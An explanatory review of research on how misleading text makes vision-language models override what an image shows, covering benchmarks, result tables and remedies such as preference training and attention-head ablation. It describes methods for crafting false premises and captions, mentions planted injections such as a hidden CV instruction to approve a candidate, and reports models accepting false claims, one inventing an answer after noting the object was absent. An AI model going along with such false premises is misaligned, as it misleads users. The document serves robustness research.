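# Knowledge-conflict induction: how misleading context makes vision-language models disregard what they see

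## What a knowledge conflict is and how one is induced

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Its answer to a question about a picture can draw on the picture, any accompanying text, and stored knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training. These sources usually agree. A knowledge conflict occurs when two of them support different answers. Researchers create such conflicts because when all the sources agree, the answer doesn't show which ones the model relied on.

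When a VLM is shown a photograph of three waterlilies and asked how many there are, it answers three. When asked to "describe the four waterlilies", it may describe four, including details of a flower that isn't there. The example comes from *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which kept only images that the model had first counted correctly. Since the model could count the flowers, the likely cause of the error is the number in the request. That number is an injected claim, a statement that an experimenter or an attacker adds to the model's input and that is false of the image or of the world.

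### How an image and a sentence become one input

A common way to build a VLM is to start from a language model, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. To let images in, developers add a vision encoder, a second network that turns patches of the image into vectors of its own. A small connector then maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the result as a single sequence:

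x = [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ]

The p's are the image vectors after the connector has mapped them, and the e's are the text vectors. The language model processes the whole row together and produces its answer one token at a time.

The connector can be as simple as a single linear map, with the language model's weights left unchanged. Krojer and colleagues also compared image vectors inside 15 VLMs with stored vectors for words in sentences, and a judge model rated 68% of the image vectors as interpretable in words. For instance, the vector for a patch showing a building was close to the vector for "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. Evidence from a picture therefore reaches the language model in a form similar to evidence from a sentence.

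Training doesn't rank image and text either. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), which documents one recent VLM, developers can interleave image tokens with text tokens, and the training objective doesn't score the image tokens. The model learns to predict text, and the image matters to the objective only as far as it helps with that prediction.

What happens inside the sequence is mostly a matter of attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information from one position to another. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give the score that governs how strongly position i draws on position j, in simplified form, as

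score(i, j) = hᵢ · hⱼ / √d

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors at the two positions and d is their length. The score depends on content alone. No term in it records where either vector came from. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar point about data and instructions: a language model has no inherent way to separate them, since all it does is predict the next token.

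A VLM can learn to treat pictures and sentences differently, because image vectors and text vectors differ, but its design has no built-in order of authority between them. Zhang, Huang and Gu propose to supply one by labelling every token with its origin (the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's text, or outside material) and adding to the attention score a learned term that depends on the labels. Their scheme targets commands hidden in outside material and leaves the user's own request alone. The false number of waterlilies is part of that request, and it isn't a command. Even with perfect labels, someone would still have to decide whether to trust the sentence or the photograph about the number of flowers.

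### Three sources and three pairs

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, give the definition its formal shape. They treat the image, the supplied text and the stored knowledge as three sources, and represent each source i by F(i), the set of single factual statements that it supports. Two statements a and b are incompatible, written a ⊥ b, if they can't both be true in the context at hand. The conflict between sources i and j is then the set of incompatible pairs:

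C(i, j) = { (a, b) : a ∈ F(i), b ∈ F(j), a ⊥ b }

In the waterlilies example, the image supports "there are three" and the request supports "there are four", so the two conflict on at least one claim. Stored knowledge is irrelevant to the number of flowers in a particular pond.

Any two of the three sources can conflict. In the waterlilies example, the image conflicts with the supplied text. A conflict between the image and stored knowledge requires an unusual picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 images of everyday objects in the wrong colour, including a blue strawberry. The right answer is blue if the user asks about the strawberry in the image, and red if the user asks what colour strawberries usually are. Supplied text can also conflict with stored knowledge, as when a passage gives a false answer to a factual question and the image, if there is one, is irrelevant.

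Tang and colleagues built a test set with all three pairs, and their methods show how much craft goes into a good contradiction:

- For image against text, they had a commercial model list five to ten facts visible in a photograph. It then wrote a description of 80 to 150 words that kept some true details, such as colours, and got at least three facts wrong.
- For image against stored knowledge, they took computer-generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand, and told the model to reason in four set steps so that it couldn't slip away with a short answer.
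- For text against stored knowledge, they took questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions, listed the wrong answers as possible reasons, and invited the model to answer from its own knowledge if it disagreed.

An experimenter can put a contradiction in the input but can't guarantee that it will enter the model's reasoning. Tang and colleagues call a contradiction in the input an objective conflict. An effective conflict occurs when a step of the reasoning relies on incompatible facts. In their tests of three models, between 78% and 90% of the samples with an objective conflict also showed an effective one, though the figure was only 60% for one model on the odd pictures. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, since the researchers designed the inputs to provoke conflicts.

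### Hallucination and pixel attacks

VLMs also hallucinate without misleading context. A model asked to describe a beach may add a parasol that isn't in the photograph. This spontaneous hallucination is a mismatch between the response and the input. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a mismatch within the input itself. In the paper's example, the image shows a dog surfing, with no ball, and the user asks what colour the ball is. A model that answers "green" has accepted the question's false premise.

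The two kinds of error can't be told apart from the answer alone, and researchers often call both hallucination. Removing the claim distinguishes them. If the parasol appears in the answer with or without the claim, the claim didn't put it there. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, hold the image and the question fixed and vary only the text, so any systematic change in the answers must come from the text. Tang and colleagues conclude that in a knowledge conflict the model may well have access to the right information and fail because it follows the wrong source.

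A knowledge conflict also differs from an attack on the pixels. In a pixel attack, the attacker computes a tiny change to the values of many pixels, often using the model's own gradients, so that the model's answer changes but the photograph looks the same to a person. In a knowledge conflict, anyone who reads the injected claim and looks at the picture can spot the contradiction. Some experimenters place the false claim inside the picture, for example as visible writing, and this still counts as a knowledge conflict because the claim remains legible.

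### The text-only origins

Researchers used this method on text before they used it on images. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) studied systems that answer a question from a passage of text. They used entity substitution, which replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another name. For example, one passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When the researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

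The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, then sorted its new answers into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. The substitute was the desired answer because the task was to read the passage. A model trained on one set of questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. It reverted to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Larger models favored the original answer more. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, its share of all original and substitute answers rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

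*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) reports that entity substitution was the most popular way to test conflicting knowledge by January 2024. Its weakness is that swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, and the rest may still point to the old answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument.

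Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first asked each of eight language models a question without a passage and recorded its answer and the background it gave. They then picked a different answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a coherent paragraph supporting it. They used an automatic check to discard paragraphs that didn't support the new answer. They also discarded questions on which the model changed its original answer when given its own background as evidence.

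The models stuck largely to memory under entity substitution, but they usually adopted the false answer when fluent paragraphs supported it. When two false paragraphs were the only evidence, memory accounted for 8.9% of GPT-4's answers and 3.7% of ChatGPT's, counting only answers that matched either the remembered or the false one. Because the same models took both versions of the test, the difference must lie mainly in how the researchers wrote the false claim. When the models saw one paragraph supporting each answer, the shares from memory rose to 65.4% for GPT-4 and 43.0% for ChatGPT, which Xie and colleagues read as confirmation bias. How often a model sticks to memory therefore depends on the quality of the false text and on the other evidence presented with it.

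### The general experiment

Experiments on VLMs inherit this design. The details differ a good deal from one study to the next, but the skeleton is much the same:

1. **Record a baseline.** For most purposes this is the image-only baseline, the model's answer to the same question with the image and without the injected claim. If stored knowledge is one of the rivals, the researcher also needs an answer from memory. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, ask for that answer five times and drop the question unless all five agree.
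2. **Choose a wrong target answer.** It should be specific and of the right kind: four for three, Taiwan for Germany. Longpre and colleagues found that when they put a word where a number belonged, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.
3. **Write a claim that supports the target.** This may be one word inside a question, a caption, or several paragraphs of argument.
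4. **Add the claim and ask again.** Ideally nothing else changes. The waterlily test falls a little short here, since the request shifts from "how many" to "describe" as the false number comes in. Lai and Huang add true and irrelevant sentences as controls, to separate the effect of a falsehood from the effect of having any text at all.
5. **Classify the new answer.** It may match the baseline, match the target, or do neither.

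Experimenters need to control the order of the material as carefully as its wording. When Xie and colleagues gave Llama2-7B one paragraph supporting its remembered answer and one supporting a false answer, it answered from memory 33% of the time with the supporting paragraph first and 83% of the time with the false one first. If the false claim always appears in the same place, an experimenter could mistake the model's preference for a position as a preference for a source.

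The last step involves a choice of answer format. Xie and colleagues made the models choose between the remembered answer, the false answer and "uncertain", which makes scoring easy but prevents the models from answering in their own words. Lai and Huang let the model answer freely and have another model mark the answer right, half right or wrong. A free answer can also point out the mistake, which is surely the best response in the waterlilies example.

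### Who supplies the false claim outside the laboratory

Misleading context often comes from an honest user who miscounted or misremembers the picture. A record can also be out of date, like an inventory entry that was correct last month but now accompanies a photograph of a half-empty shelf. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial plants, lists stale values, user-entered context and retrieved documents among what a system should keep separate from trusted plant data. It argues that trust should depend on where evidence came from, because a statement's wording doesn't show whether it is true.

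Other claims come from outside. Lee and colleagues note that VLMs now work with web pages, PDFs, screenshots and scanned documents, any of which can be wrong. Some of the errors will be deliberate. Zhang, Huang and Gu assume an attacker who can plant text in web pages, emails, support tickets or tool output, and Xie and colleagues worry about a hijacked tool that returns disinformation.

Most security work on these channels concerns planted commands. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. A filter might catch the best-known phrasings of such commands, but David C warns that an attacker can always find others. A false caption is harder to screen for because it contains no command, so a filter would have to check it against the picture.

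## Questions that assume something false about the image

A question can introduce a false claim without stating it. In *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, a picture with no cat. The model answered no when asked whether there was a cat, but described one when asked what colour the cat was.

Qian and colleagues at Apple built MAD-Bench, a test of 1,000 image-prompt pairs covering five kinds of deception. In 778 pairs, the prompt asks about an object that isn't in the picture. The other prompts describe the wrong scene (115), misread visible text (51), miscount objects (32) or give an object a wrong attribute, such as its colour (24). GPT-4o wrote the prompts and the researchers filtered them by hand. They avoided questions beginning with "is", "are" or "can" because the best models already handled false claims in that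 form.

GPT-4o also judged whether each prompt had misled the model being tested, and it agreed with human judges on 98% of a sample of 500 answers. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, resisted 82.8% of the deceptions, and GPT-4o resisted 82.4%. Of the other 17 models, Qwen-VL-Chat did best with 74.2%, and 15 scored below 50%. Ferret and Kosmos-2, which can draw boxes around the objects they mention, scored lowest, both under 4%. Qian and colleagues suspect that these two models were trained only on objects that were present in the image, and so matched whatever the prompt named to the nearest thing in the picture.

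The researchers then began each prompt with a long warning to think step by step, compare the question's objects, numbers and colours with the picture, and point out any mismatch. GPT-4V's score rose to 92.2%. The score of MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5, a small open model, rose from 18.7% to 82.3%, so it must already have been able to detect most of the contradictions. The warning seemed to lower scores on prompts with wrong numbers. GPT-4V fell from 51.6% to 41.4% on these, and three of the other four models that received the warning also got worse. But there were only 32 such prompts, so GPT-4V's drop amounts to three or four questions.

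The larger weakness of MAD-Bench is that every prompt in it is deceptive. A model that always contradicted the user would get a perfect score, so a higher score after a warning could partly reflect a general tendency to reject what questions assume.

### Three kinds of conflict, three remedies

Zhang and colleagues, who supplied the example of the surfing dog and the imaginary ball, gave these conflicts a formal definition. They write V for the image and T for the text, and say that a modality conflict exists when

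Info(V) ≠ Info(T)

Taken literally, this would cover almost any question, since no question mentions everything in a picture. Three narrower definitions do the real work:

- **Object conflict:** Obj(T) ⊈ Obj(V). The text mentions an object that the image lacks, such as a cat when there is only a dog.
- **Attribute conflict:** the image contains the object, but Attr(o) differs between text and image. The text has a red apple and the image a green one.
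- **Relationship conflict:** the image contains both objects, but Rel(o₁, o₂) differs. The text has the cat on the table and the image has it on the floor.

Zhang and colleagues built their dataset, MMMC, from a collection of photographs that came with lists of the objects, attributes and relationships in each picture. A language model replaced one element of a genuine question with something that the picture lacked, much as entity substitution does with a passage of text. The same model wrote the correct reply. The researchers told it which element was missing and did not give it the picture, so its own visual errors couldn't affect the answers. After human checks, the dataset held 20,000 sets of image, question and answer, 2,000 of them reserved for testing.

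GPT-4o accepted the false assumption in 57% of the test questions, so it did much worse than on MAD-Bench, where it had resisted 82% of the deceptions. The mix of questions probably explains some of the gap, because MAD-Bench consists mostly of missing objects, which Zhang and colleagues found that models handle better than wrong attributes or relationships. GPT-4o had also written the MAD-Bench prompts, which may have helped it. Newer open models still handle missing objects better. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 31% of false objects on MMMC, 56% of false attributes and 59% of false relationships.

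Zhang and colleagues compared three remedies. The simplest was a one-line instruction to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. The second was supervised fine-tuning, or further training on questions paired with correct answers, using 10,000 questions. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. An answer scored +1 if a judge model rated it consistent with the reference answer and −1 otherwise. This training used only 1,000 questions. For each remedy, the table gives the text-following rate, which is the share of all answers that adopt the false claim.

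| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 57.0% | – | – |

These figures come from a GPT-4o judge. Zhang and colleagues also report figures from Llama-3.3-70B, but these are a less independent check because that model also supplied the rewards during training. Reinforcement learning ranked first under both judges for every model that received it.

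The warning helped two models, had little effect on three, and made the smallest, Qwen2-VL-2B, much worse, so it evidently helps only models that can act on it.

Reinforcement learning achieved the lowest text-following rates, but training was unstable. The researchers stopped at 1,000 questions because longer training made the models collapse, yet InstructBLIP still collapsed. Partway through training, it began to pad its answers to the maximum length with repetitive and irrelevant text, and their average quality fell from 1.85 to 1.48 on a scale of 0 to 4. Its lower text-following rate is therefore not an improvement, because a nonsensical answer can't accept a false assumption. InstructBLIP also lost three-quarters of its score on two general benchmarks, while Qwen2-VL-7B lost almost nothing on most of the benchmarks.

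### What the assumption adds

A model might describe an object that isn't in an image because it misperceives the image, because such objects often appear in similar scenes, or because the question assumed the object was there. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) presents HalluScope, a test that tries to separate these causes by asking four questions about each image. For a photograph of a baseball game, the first three ask whether the image contains a baseball bat (it does), a statue (it doesn't) and a baseball cap (it doesn't, though one would fit the scene). The fourth assumes the cap is there and asks what logo appears on it.

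The researchers computed how much more often each pair of objects in their image collection appears together than chance would predict. They then chose a plausible missing object by picking the absent one with the strongest links to everything in the picture.

InternVL3.5-8B correctly answered 98.6% of questions about present objects and 94.1% of those about unrelated absent objects. Its score fell to 64.9% on plausible absent objects, and when the question assumed such an object was present, the model objected only 41.6% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.6% on plausible absent objects and 6.3% when the question assumed they were present. The four question types had the same order of difficulty for all five models tested. Poor visual recognition can't be the main reason, since all five did well on the questions about the bats and statues.

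The last two questions are hard to compare because they differ in form as well as in what they assume. "Does the image contain a cap?" can be answered with no, whereas "What logo is on the cap?" asks for a description, and a model may be less likely to object to a question of that form whatever it assumes. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that keeps the form the same. It pairs an object in each of 258 photographs with a lookalike that isn't there, such as a newspaper with a magazine. A typical question asks whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half of the picture. The control asks the same kind of question about an absent object that looks like nothing in the scene.

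Wang and colleagues tested ten models and retested five of them in a mode where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. On average, the models confirmed that the newspaper was there 97% of the time and correctly denied that the magazine was there 78% of the time. They rejected the false assumption in 73% of the questions about an unrelated absent object, but in only 44% of those about an absent object that resembled something in the picture. Wang and colleagues connect the effect of these assumptions with work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in 1975 that people were more likely to report having seen an object if an earlier question had presupposed it.

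Written reasoning lowered the average rejection rate on lookalikes from 61% to 40% for the five models that could run with or without it, and from 75% to 37% for Qwen3.5-Plus. In one case the question asked whether the licence plate was to the left or the right of a street sign. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that there was no licence plate, then wrote that it had to answer, and used a nearby sign in place of the plate. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors were on photographs where the same model had correctly answered that the object was absent when asked directly.

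In MAD-Bench, by contrast, a warning to think step by step raised scores, but it included an instruction to compare the question with the picture. Wang and colleagues' questions had no such instruction and offered two answers, both wrong. Reasoning probably helps when the model uses it to check the question's assumption and hurts when the model uses it to find an answer that fits.

More forceful wording does not consistently make models invent more details. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 images that each lacked a detail, such as a legible name on a badge, and asked about it at five levels of pressure. The mildest prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible, and the strongest ordered the model to supply it without refusing. Three models invented details far more often when asked to transcribe the name than when asked whether it was visible. With stronger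 prompts, the rates rose and fell in a different pattern for each model. The strongest prompts were also flawed, because those about clocks asked for the "name" on the clock instead of the time.

### Training a model to object

Models may accept false assumptions partly because their training questions contain none. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) argues this about a training set in which every question concerns an object in the picture. Its evidence is a handful of examples. In one, four versions of Qwen3.5-9B were asked about a bicycle when the picture showed a scooter. The three trained on questions and answers invented details of the bicycle, while the fourth, trained to describe pictures, identified the scooter and rejected the question.

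Khayatan and colleagues trained on false assumptions directly. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, is a form of direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same question. Write y⁺ for the better answer and y⁻ for the worse one. For any answer y to an input x, the method compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the original, π₀:

r(y) = log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

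This is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average over all pairs of

−w · log σ( β · (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss shrinks as the model comes to favour the better answer over the worse one. The weight w runs from 1 to 3 and is the researchers' addition. A pair counts for 3 if the contrast is sharp, as when one answer says that there are no high heels in the picture and the other describes them. Near-identical answers count for 1. To get most of the pairs, Khayatan and colleagues asked the model a question with a true or a false hint about which objects were present, and so obtained sound and unsound answers in the model's own style.

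After training on 20,000 samples, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 84.7% of HalluScope's false assumptions, up from 5.9%. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 58.0% to 82.8%. Khayatan and colleagues also ran an existing test, CP-Bench, which, unlike MAD-Bench, includes questions whose assumptions are true.

| Model | False assumptions, before | False assumptions, after | True assumptions, before | True assumptions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
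| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.5% | 73.5% | 100% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2% | 75.0% | 88.0% | 69.6% |

The original LLaVA-1.5 accepted almost every assumption, true or false, which explains its perfect score on the true ones. Still, after the training, both models do worse on questions without false assumptions, and LLaVA-1.5 is also worse at confirming objects that are present (84.3%, down from 94.9%). Based on the CP-Bench figures, the training raises a model's overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the questions it receives rest on a false assumption. Few users are likely to be wrong that often. The training could still be worthwhile where inventing a detail does more harm than objecting needlessly.

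### Counting objects that aren't there

The experiments so far need a judge to decide whether an answer accepts the false assumption. With counting, a simple rule can decide this, and the experimenter can choose exactly how far the claimed count is from the true one. Counting is the task in the waterlily example from *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, which Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

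The researchers tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro) on CountBench, a set of 491 captioned pictures with known numbers of objects. If a model correctly counted N objects, they asked it to "Describe the N+k [objects] in the image", with k running from 1 to 5. The model could write up to 75 tokens, and a program extracted the first number that wasn't negated. The answer counted as conforming to the request if that number was N+k and as correcting it if the number was N.

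With two to four objects in the picture, the models usually gave the true count. They went along with the false count in the request in roughly 20 to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. Above four objects, that rate rose towards 80 to 90%, corrections almost disappeared, and the size of the error no longer mattered much. Even when the researchers overstated the count by 10, 20 or 50, the models tended to accept it, and one described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. Of the three models, only LLaVA-OneVision still corrected a fair share of these extreme requests.

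Rudman and colleagues link the change at four objects to the models' confidence. When the models answered the plain counting question, they gave most of the probability to the true count for up to four objects, but from five onwards some of it spread to the next few numbers. Across individual pictures, though, these probabilities correlated only moderately with conformity for Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37), and hardly at all for LLaVA-OneVision (0.10). Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in conformity.

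The models counted seven objects correctly only about half the time, so some of the selected pictures must have passed the first test through lucky guesses. If a model is uncertain whether a picture shows seven objects or eight, accepting a user's count of eight is reasonable. The same reasoning doesn't justify accepting the claim of fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine, since no plausible miscount is that large.

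### Switching off attention heads

In each layer of a transformer, several small components called attention heads carry out attention side by side. Rudman and colleagues wanted to know whether particular heads pass the false number from the request to the answer. They tested this by ablation, which means disabling a component to see what changes. If a head produces an output Hₜ at each of T tokens, its mean output is

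μ = (1/T) · (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T)

In mean ablation, the experimenter replaces every Hₜ with μ. The head still contributes an output of roughly its normal size, but the output is identical everywhere, so it can no longer convey what was at any particular position, including the position of the false number. The search for the responsible heads went as follows:

1. Collect the requests to which a model responds with the false count.
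2. Ablate one head, repeat the requests, and record how many answers switch to the true count.
3. Restore the head and do the same for every other head.
4. Rank the heads by the share of answers they switched.
5. Ablate the top one, three, five and ten together, and keep the group that works best.

Ablating the single best attention head corrected 49% of the false counts in LLaVA-OneVision, 39% in Qwen2-VL and 31% in Janus-Pro. The best group had ten heads for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro but only three for Qwen2-VL. Ablating ten heads in Qwen2-VL reduced the success rate from 67% to 3%, probably because it began to damage the model's ability to write answers at all.

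As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table shows the answers to misleading requests, averaged over the five sizes of error.

| Model | Answer gives | No ablation | Random heads | Chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | False count | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% |
| | True count | 45.7% | 48.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | False count | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% |
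| | True count | 37.7% | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | False count | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% |
| | True count | 30.5% | 34.0% | 70.9% |

Random ablation changed the figures by less than six percentage points, so the effect depends on which heads the researchers disable. Targeted ablation also removed invented details. Janus-Pro first described four croissants on a cutting board, two side by side and two overlapping, but after the ablation it described only the two that were there.

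The share of answers giving the true count rose by less than the share giving the false count fell. In Qwen2-VL, the share giving neither count rose from about 6% to 26%, and it rose less in the other two models. Some of these answers contain no number. They avoid the error but don't mention the mistake in the request.

The plain counting question checks whether the models could still count. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 76.9% to 81.2% on it, and the other two models' scores changed by less than a point.

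The heads' function is less clear than their location. Part of it is copying the number from the request. The requests gave the number as a digit, and before the ablation 44% of Janus-Pro's answers also used a digit, nearly always the wrong one. Afterwards, fewer than 3% used a digit. All three models also attended more to the image once the heads were off, with the largest increase in LLaVA-OneVision. But Rudman and colleagues found no common pattern in what the strongest heads themselves attend to. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attends almost entirely to nearby text, while the top head in Janus-Pro attends mainly to the image.

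LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders and connect them differently, but both were built from the same language model, Qwen2. They share half of their ten most influential heads, including the top two, which are both in the first layer. This strongly suggests that the tendency to repeat the request comes from the language model and existed before the vision encoder was added. Janus-Pro, which was built from a different language model, has a different set of influential heads, though its strongest is also in the first layer.

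The same heads also affect how the models respond to false claims about colour. The researchers asked the models to describe objects in a false colour, for example a yellow banana that the request called purple, and ablated the heads they had identified through counting. Acceptance of the false colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Since the colour pictures were not used to choose the heads, this is good evidence that the heads' role is not limited to counting. Before ablation, the models usually accepted the false colour even though it contradicted both the image and what they had learned about the object.

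Disabling heads that copy from the prompt could easily break tasks where copying is correct. Rudman and colleagues tested this by telling the models to repeat a sentence if the image contained a certain object. Two models did as well as before, and Qwen2-VL dropped from 100% to 96%. Scores changed by less than two points on MM-Vet, a broad test of visual skills, and by at most one point on POPE, a test of whether models can tell if objects are present. None of these tests covers cases where the user is right and the model has misread the image, and a model that copies less from the prompt may make less use of the user's correct information.

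The three models are small by current standards, and Rudman and colleagues caution that the particular heads and the effects of ablating them may not carry over to much larger models. The method also needs access to a model's internals. Developers have this access, but someone who uses a commercial model through a website or app can change only the prompt.

### Heads that push and heads that resist

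Jiang and colleagues searched for responsible heads in five other open models, using the object questions from MMMC and a different technique called path patching. They ran each model twice on the same image, once with a question that makes a false assumption and once with an honest version. For the false question x, they measured how far the model leaned towards the wrong answer:

L(x) = log p(wrong answer | x) − log p(right answer | x)

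They then copied the output of one head from the honest run into the false run and recomputed L. A fall in L meant that the head had been moving the model towards the false assumption, and a rise meant that it had been moving the model away from it.

Every model had some heads that pushed it to accept false assumptions and others that resisted them. In total, the pushing heads had about one and a half times the effect of the resisting heads. Their effect was also spread across more heads, with the top five pushing heads accounting for 14% of the push on average and the top five resisting heads for 27% of the resistance. When the researchers disabled pushing heads, the models accepted fewer false assumptions, and when they disabled resisting heads, the models accepted more. The pushing heads they had found using false assumptions about objects also mattered for false assumptions about attributes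 and relationships.

Both groups lie mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Rudman and colleagues found many of their strongest heads in the first. The two studies used different models and measured different things. A counting request contains the number that the model then repeats, so an early head that copies tokens could be enough. A question about a missing object requires the model to produce a word that may not be in the question, which seems to need later processing. The two sets of heads could belong to one mechanism or to two, and finding out would require testing both tasks on the same model.

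Jiang and colleagues also developed a method, MACI, that switches off the pushing heads only when it detects a conflict from the activity of the resisting heads. Acceptance of false objects fell by 4 to 5 points in two Qwen models and by 18 to 22 points in the other three. On questions without false assumptions, accuracy changed by no more than two points in three models but fell by 4.7 points in InternVL3-8B and 6.5 in LLaVA-7B, two of the models that had improved most on false objects.

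## A false description placed beside the image

In the experiments described so far, the false claim was part of the question or request. It can also come separately, in a caption or note that contains enough information to answer the question without the image. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao et al., 2025) tested ten VLMs with such descriptions and reported a "blind faith in text". Other experiments support a narrower conclusion, because some models follow the image and others follow the image or the text depending on the task.

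### Matching, corrupted and irrelevant text

Deng and colleagues asked each question about an image with three kinds of text. One question was which green vegetable was on a pizza, and the photograph showed peppers. The matching text mentioned slices of green pepper, the corrupted text mentioned broccoli florets, and the irrelevant text was a Wikipedia passage about the early life of a Kentucky lawyer. Each text appeared once, without the repeated arguments a persistent user might add.

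The researchers gave GPT-4o the image, the question and the right answer, and asked it to write the matching and corrupted texts as short descriptions with similar sentence structures. The matching text alone should lead a reader to the right answer, and the corrupted text alone to a wrong one. The researchers checked this by giving models the text without the image. On questions about everyday photographs, GPT-4o scored 90% with the matching text and 18% with the corrupted text.

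Unlike MAD-Bench, this test also includes true statements, so a model that rejected all text would miss the help that the matching descriptions offer.

The 5,500 questions cover four domains: everyday photographs (1,000 questions from VQAv2), scanned documents (1,000 from DocVQA), math problems with figures (1,000 from MathVista) and web pages whose brand the model has to identify (2,500). The four commercial models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The six open ones were Phi3.5, Molmo-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and three sizes of LLaVA-NeXT. A sentence before the text warned that the text might contain errors.

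### The text preference ratio

For each question, the researchers recorded the model's answer from the image alone, its answer from the text alone, and its answer from both together. They set aside the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers agreed, since the combined answer then can't show which source the model followed. Among the remaining questions, p_img is the share of combined answers that match the image-only answer, and p_txt is the share that match the text-only answer. The text preference ratio is

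TPR = p_txt / (p_txt + p_img)

Suppose that on 100 such questions a model gives the image-only answer 60 times, the text-only answer 20 times and some other answer 20 times. Its ratio is 20/80, or 25%.

Normalised accuracy measures how much the text helps or harms:

normalised accuracy = accuracy with image and text / accuracy with the image alone

The table shows what the corrupted descriptions did on VQAv2.

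| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy, with false text | Normalised accuracy | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 101.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 90.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 59.4% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 73.8% | 52.4% |
| Molmo-7B | 76.3% | 49.3% | 64.6% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 51.7% | 67.6% |
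| Phi3.5 | 75.7% | 35.2% | 46.6% | 74.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0% | 37.6% | 46.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 51.0% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 36.1% | 85.5% |

The size of the effect varies greatly. Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest accuracy on the images alone but still lost 35 points when a false description was added.

Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio is close to GPT-4o's, but its accuracy fell more than four times as much. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, and Qwen2-VL-7B must have given many of these. Some may have differed from a source's answer only in wording, because the researchers compared answers by exact match. A low ratio therefore does not guarantee that a model stays as accurate when it is given false text.

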